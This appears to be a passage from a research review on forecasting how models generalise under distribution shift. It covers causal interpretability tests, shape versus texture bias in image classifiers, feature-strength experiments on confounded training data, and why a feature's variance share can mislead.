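Li and colleagues found that causal tests can mislead, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features predict best. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues forecast which rule each of many models would follow, before running any of them on an OOD string. Huang and colleagues ran one model on every new input and judged each answer separately. This second method doesn't need correct labels for the new inputs, but it needs the inputs themselves, so a designer can't use it to anticipate problems from a shift that nobody has data for.

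The two papers also agree that passing a causal test on familiar data doesn't make a feature a good predictor elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found some representations in early layers that strongly affected the output in causal tests but were poor predictors of correct answers, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. This is similar to the weak correlation between ablation effects in the parenthesis models. Lee and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who used chat-formatted text to identify a language model's feature for refusing requests and found that it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

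It is unclear how to get from either result to a forecast for a leading language model. Li and colleagues' approach needs a population of models that learned different known rules, and nobody will pretrain 270 copies of a frontier system to obtain one. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models. Work on a single model can still produce narrower forecasts. They point to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied a model's attention patterns on a counting task, worked out what kind of input should disrupt them, and built an "illusion" that did. This is a prediction about unseen data, but it concerns one failure, not the model's behaviour in general.

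### Shape reliance and robustness

For image classifiers, a simpler predictor of accuracy under shift may be how much a network relies on shape instead of texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylised images improved accuracy on corrupted photographs, and suggested that relying on shape makes networks more robust. If this is generally true, a designer could measure a network's reliance on shape once and use it to estimate accuracy under many shifts. The usual measure, shape bias, comes from the same study's test, which uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

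*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared this measure with accuracy for 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s without extra training images, so they differed in training method but not in architecture. Earlier comparisons had mixed architectures, and an architecture could affect both shape bias and robustness without either causing the other.

Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ImageNet and closely related test sets. Among networks without adversarial training, it correlated moderately with accuracy on only one group of shifted images (sketches, other renditions and stylised photographs). Part of that correlation is nearly guaranteed, because stylised photographs preserve little besides shape. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose and then fell as shape bias increased. The most accurate of these networks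 on renditions and under adversarial attack had a shape bias of about 0.5, far below the human value of 0.96.

Other candidates explained generalisation no better. Surprisingly, the broadest correlation was with a network's ability to classify images reduced to their fine detail, which look mostly like noise to people. Networks that did this better were generally more accurate on everything except adversarial attacks, although the gains levelled off or reversed past a certain point, and even the best network classified only about 9% of these images correctly. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single bias explains generalisation. Their sample can't rule out that shape matters in combination with other features, and the adversarially trained networks were so similar to one another that trends within that group are weak evidence.

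Extra data didn't reliably change the bias either. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on an additional 100 million Flickr photographs generally performed better than the baseline but had the same shape bias of 0.21.

### Preference for shape and ability to use it

Shape bias may forecast poorly partly because it is a ratio. Consider two invented networks that each classify 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures:

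| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Network B | 400 | 600 | 0.40 |

Network A has twice the shape bias of Network B, but Network B recognises the shape almost seven times as often. The ratio measures which cue the network relies on more and is a poor guide to how well it can use either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the stylised pictures used in the standard test can also give unstable and ambiguous estimates.

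Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary convolutional networks are biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict, and concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The most important cue also varies by field, with networks for everyday photographs depending most on shape, medical networks on colour and satellite networks on texture. *Position*, a 2026 paper on texture bias, applies both kinds of test to the same tightly controlled images. It finds that networks favour texture over global shape whenever the two conflict, and that apparent reliance on shape usually comes from local fragments. These results are compatible if networks use local shape without using global shape, for example by recognising a cat from part of its ear's outline rather than from the arrangement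 of the whole animal.

Sensitivity to the arrangement of an image's parts may be a better predictor of behaviour under shift. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images made from the same pieces, arranged differently to show different objects. Recognising both objects requires more than local detail. Networks that did well on these pairs also tended to be more robust to noise. However, the comparison includes different kinds of model, so architecture or training could account for both their performance on the pairs and their robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem by fixing the architecture.

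A larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and some filled the picture with small copies of the object, which kept the details but destroyed the outline. No network fully matched the human pattern across these conditions, and all did worse than people on the silhouettes.

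The study is good evidence that networks still use shape differently from people, but it did not test whether the networks that handle silhouettes best are also the most accurate under other shifts. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale, yet it lists training on synthetic images that teach shape before texture as a possible remedy. The role of data in this gap remains an open question until someone trains such a network.

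### Predicting which of two confounded features wins

Predicting which of two particular features a model will use may be easier than predicting its robustness in general. Suppose a text classifier is trained on Spanish passages with code, labelled X, and English passages without code, labelled Y. Language and the presence of code both predict the training labels perfectly, so the classifier could use either one to label Spanish passages without code or English passages with code.

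Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, suggest that a single number for each feature, its strength, usually predicts the outcome. They covered 37 features, including language, emotional tone, capital letters and lying, in 663 pairs. For each pair, let $D_{AB}$ be the average log-odds that the classifier follows feature A instead of feature B on the two unseen combinations. The strengths $s$ are the numbers that best fit

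$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a model will favour, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 5, the log-odds in favour of language would be 4, a probability of about 98%. Strengths fitted without a given pair of features correctly predicted which of the two was favoured 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for linear probes.

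For probes, a short calculation explains why one number is enough. Suppose feature A shifts the model's activations by $+u$ or $-u$ and feature B shifts them by $+v$ or $-v$. The two training classes then differ along $u+v$, and a simple probe uses that direction. On an input where the features conflict, the activation is $u-v$ relative to the average, so the probe's score is

$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = \lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

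When two features conflict, the one that moves the activations further determines a probe's prediction, and the margin is the difference between the two features' strengths. This calculation doesn't carry over to fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes the activations. Feature strengths for fine-tuned models agreed only partly with those for probes (a rank correlation of 0.63).

Lying, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest features. A developer who trains a lie detector on data where the lies are also more emotional should therefore expect it to detect emotion instead. Harmful advice became a stronger feature when the experiment moved to a model with 27 billion parameters, while the others gained less. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuned classifiers towards it but hardly affected probes.

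Adding one of the two missing combinations to the data, labelled by the weaker feature, also helped. The classifier then got the other combination right in 69% of pairs, but it generally failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

The predictions are less dependable in some cases. Reversing which values appeared together in training sometimes changed which feature the model learned. For example, a model trained on confident, happy text and hedged, sad text learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad text and hedged, happy text learned confidence. When two features were almost equally strong, the model learned neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every input the same label. A language model wrote most of the passages, and an AI system ran most of the experiments. Its code was not checked in detail, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the individual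 figures.

### Why a feature's size can mislead

Measuring features by how much of a network's activity they account for can be misleading, as the calculation for probes also shows. Take a network whose output is $z_1 + z_2$, where the two features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Its last hidden layer could store them as $10z_1$ and $z_2$, with output weights of 0.1 and 1. The features contribute equally to the variance of the output, but the first accounts for $100/101$, or 99%, of the variance in the hidden layer. A researcher who summarised the layer by its direction of greatest variance would discard half of what determines the output. A probe trained on data in which the features coincide would rely almost exclusively on $z_1$.

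Lampinen, Chan and Hermann reported in 2024 that features a trained network computes equally well can take up very different shares of its representation, with simpler features tending to take up more. This bias also affects comparisons between networks, because two networks can look alike if they share a large, simple feature, even when they differ in a small one that determines their behaviour under shift.

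Measuring how much a network's features change during training isn't enough to predict its behaviour under distribution shift. Göring and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing theories of feature learning mostly capture how much of it takes place, not whether the resulting features are good. A network trained on cows and camels could change its features a great deal and still learn to represent the grass in the background instead of the animals.
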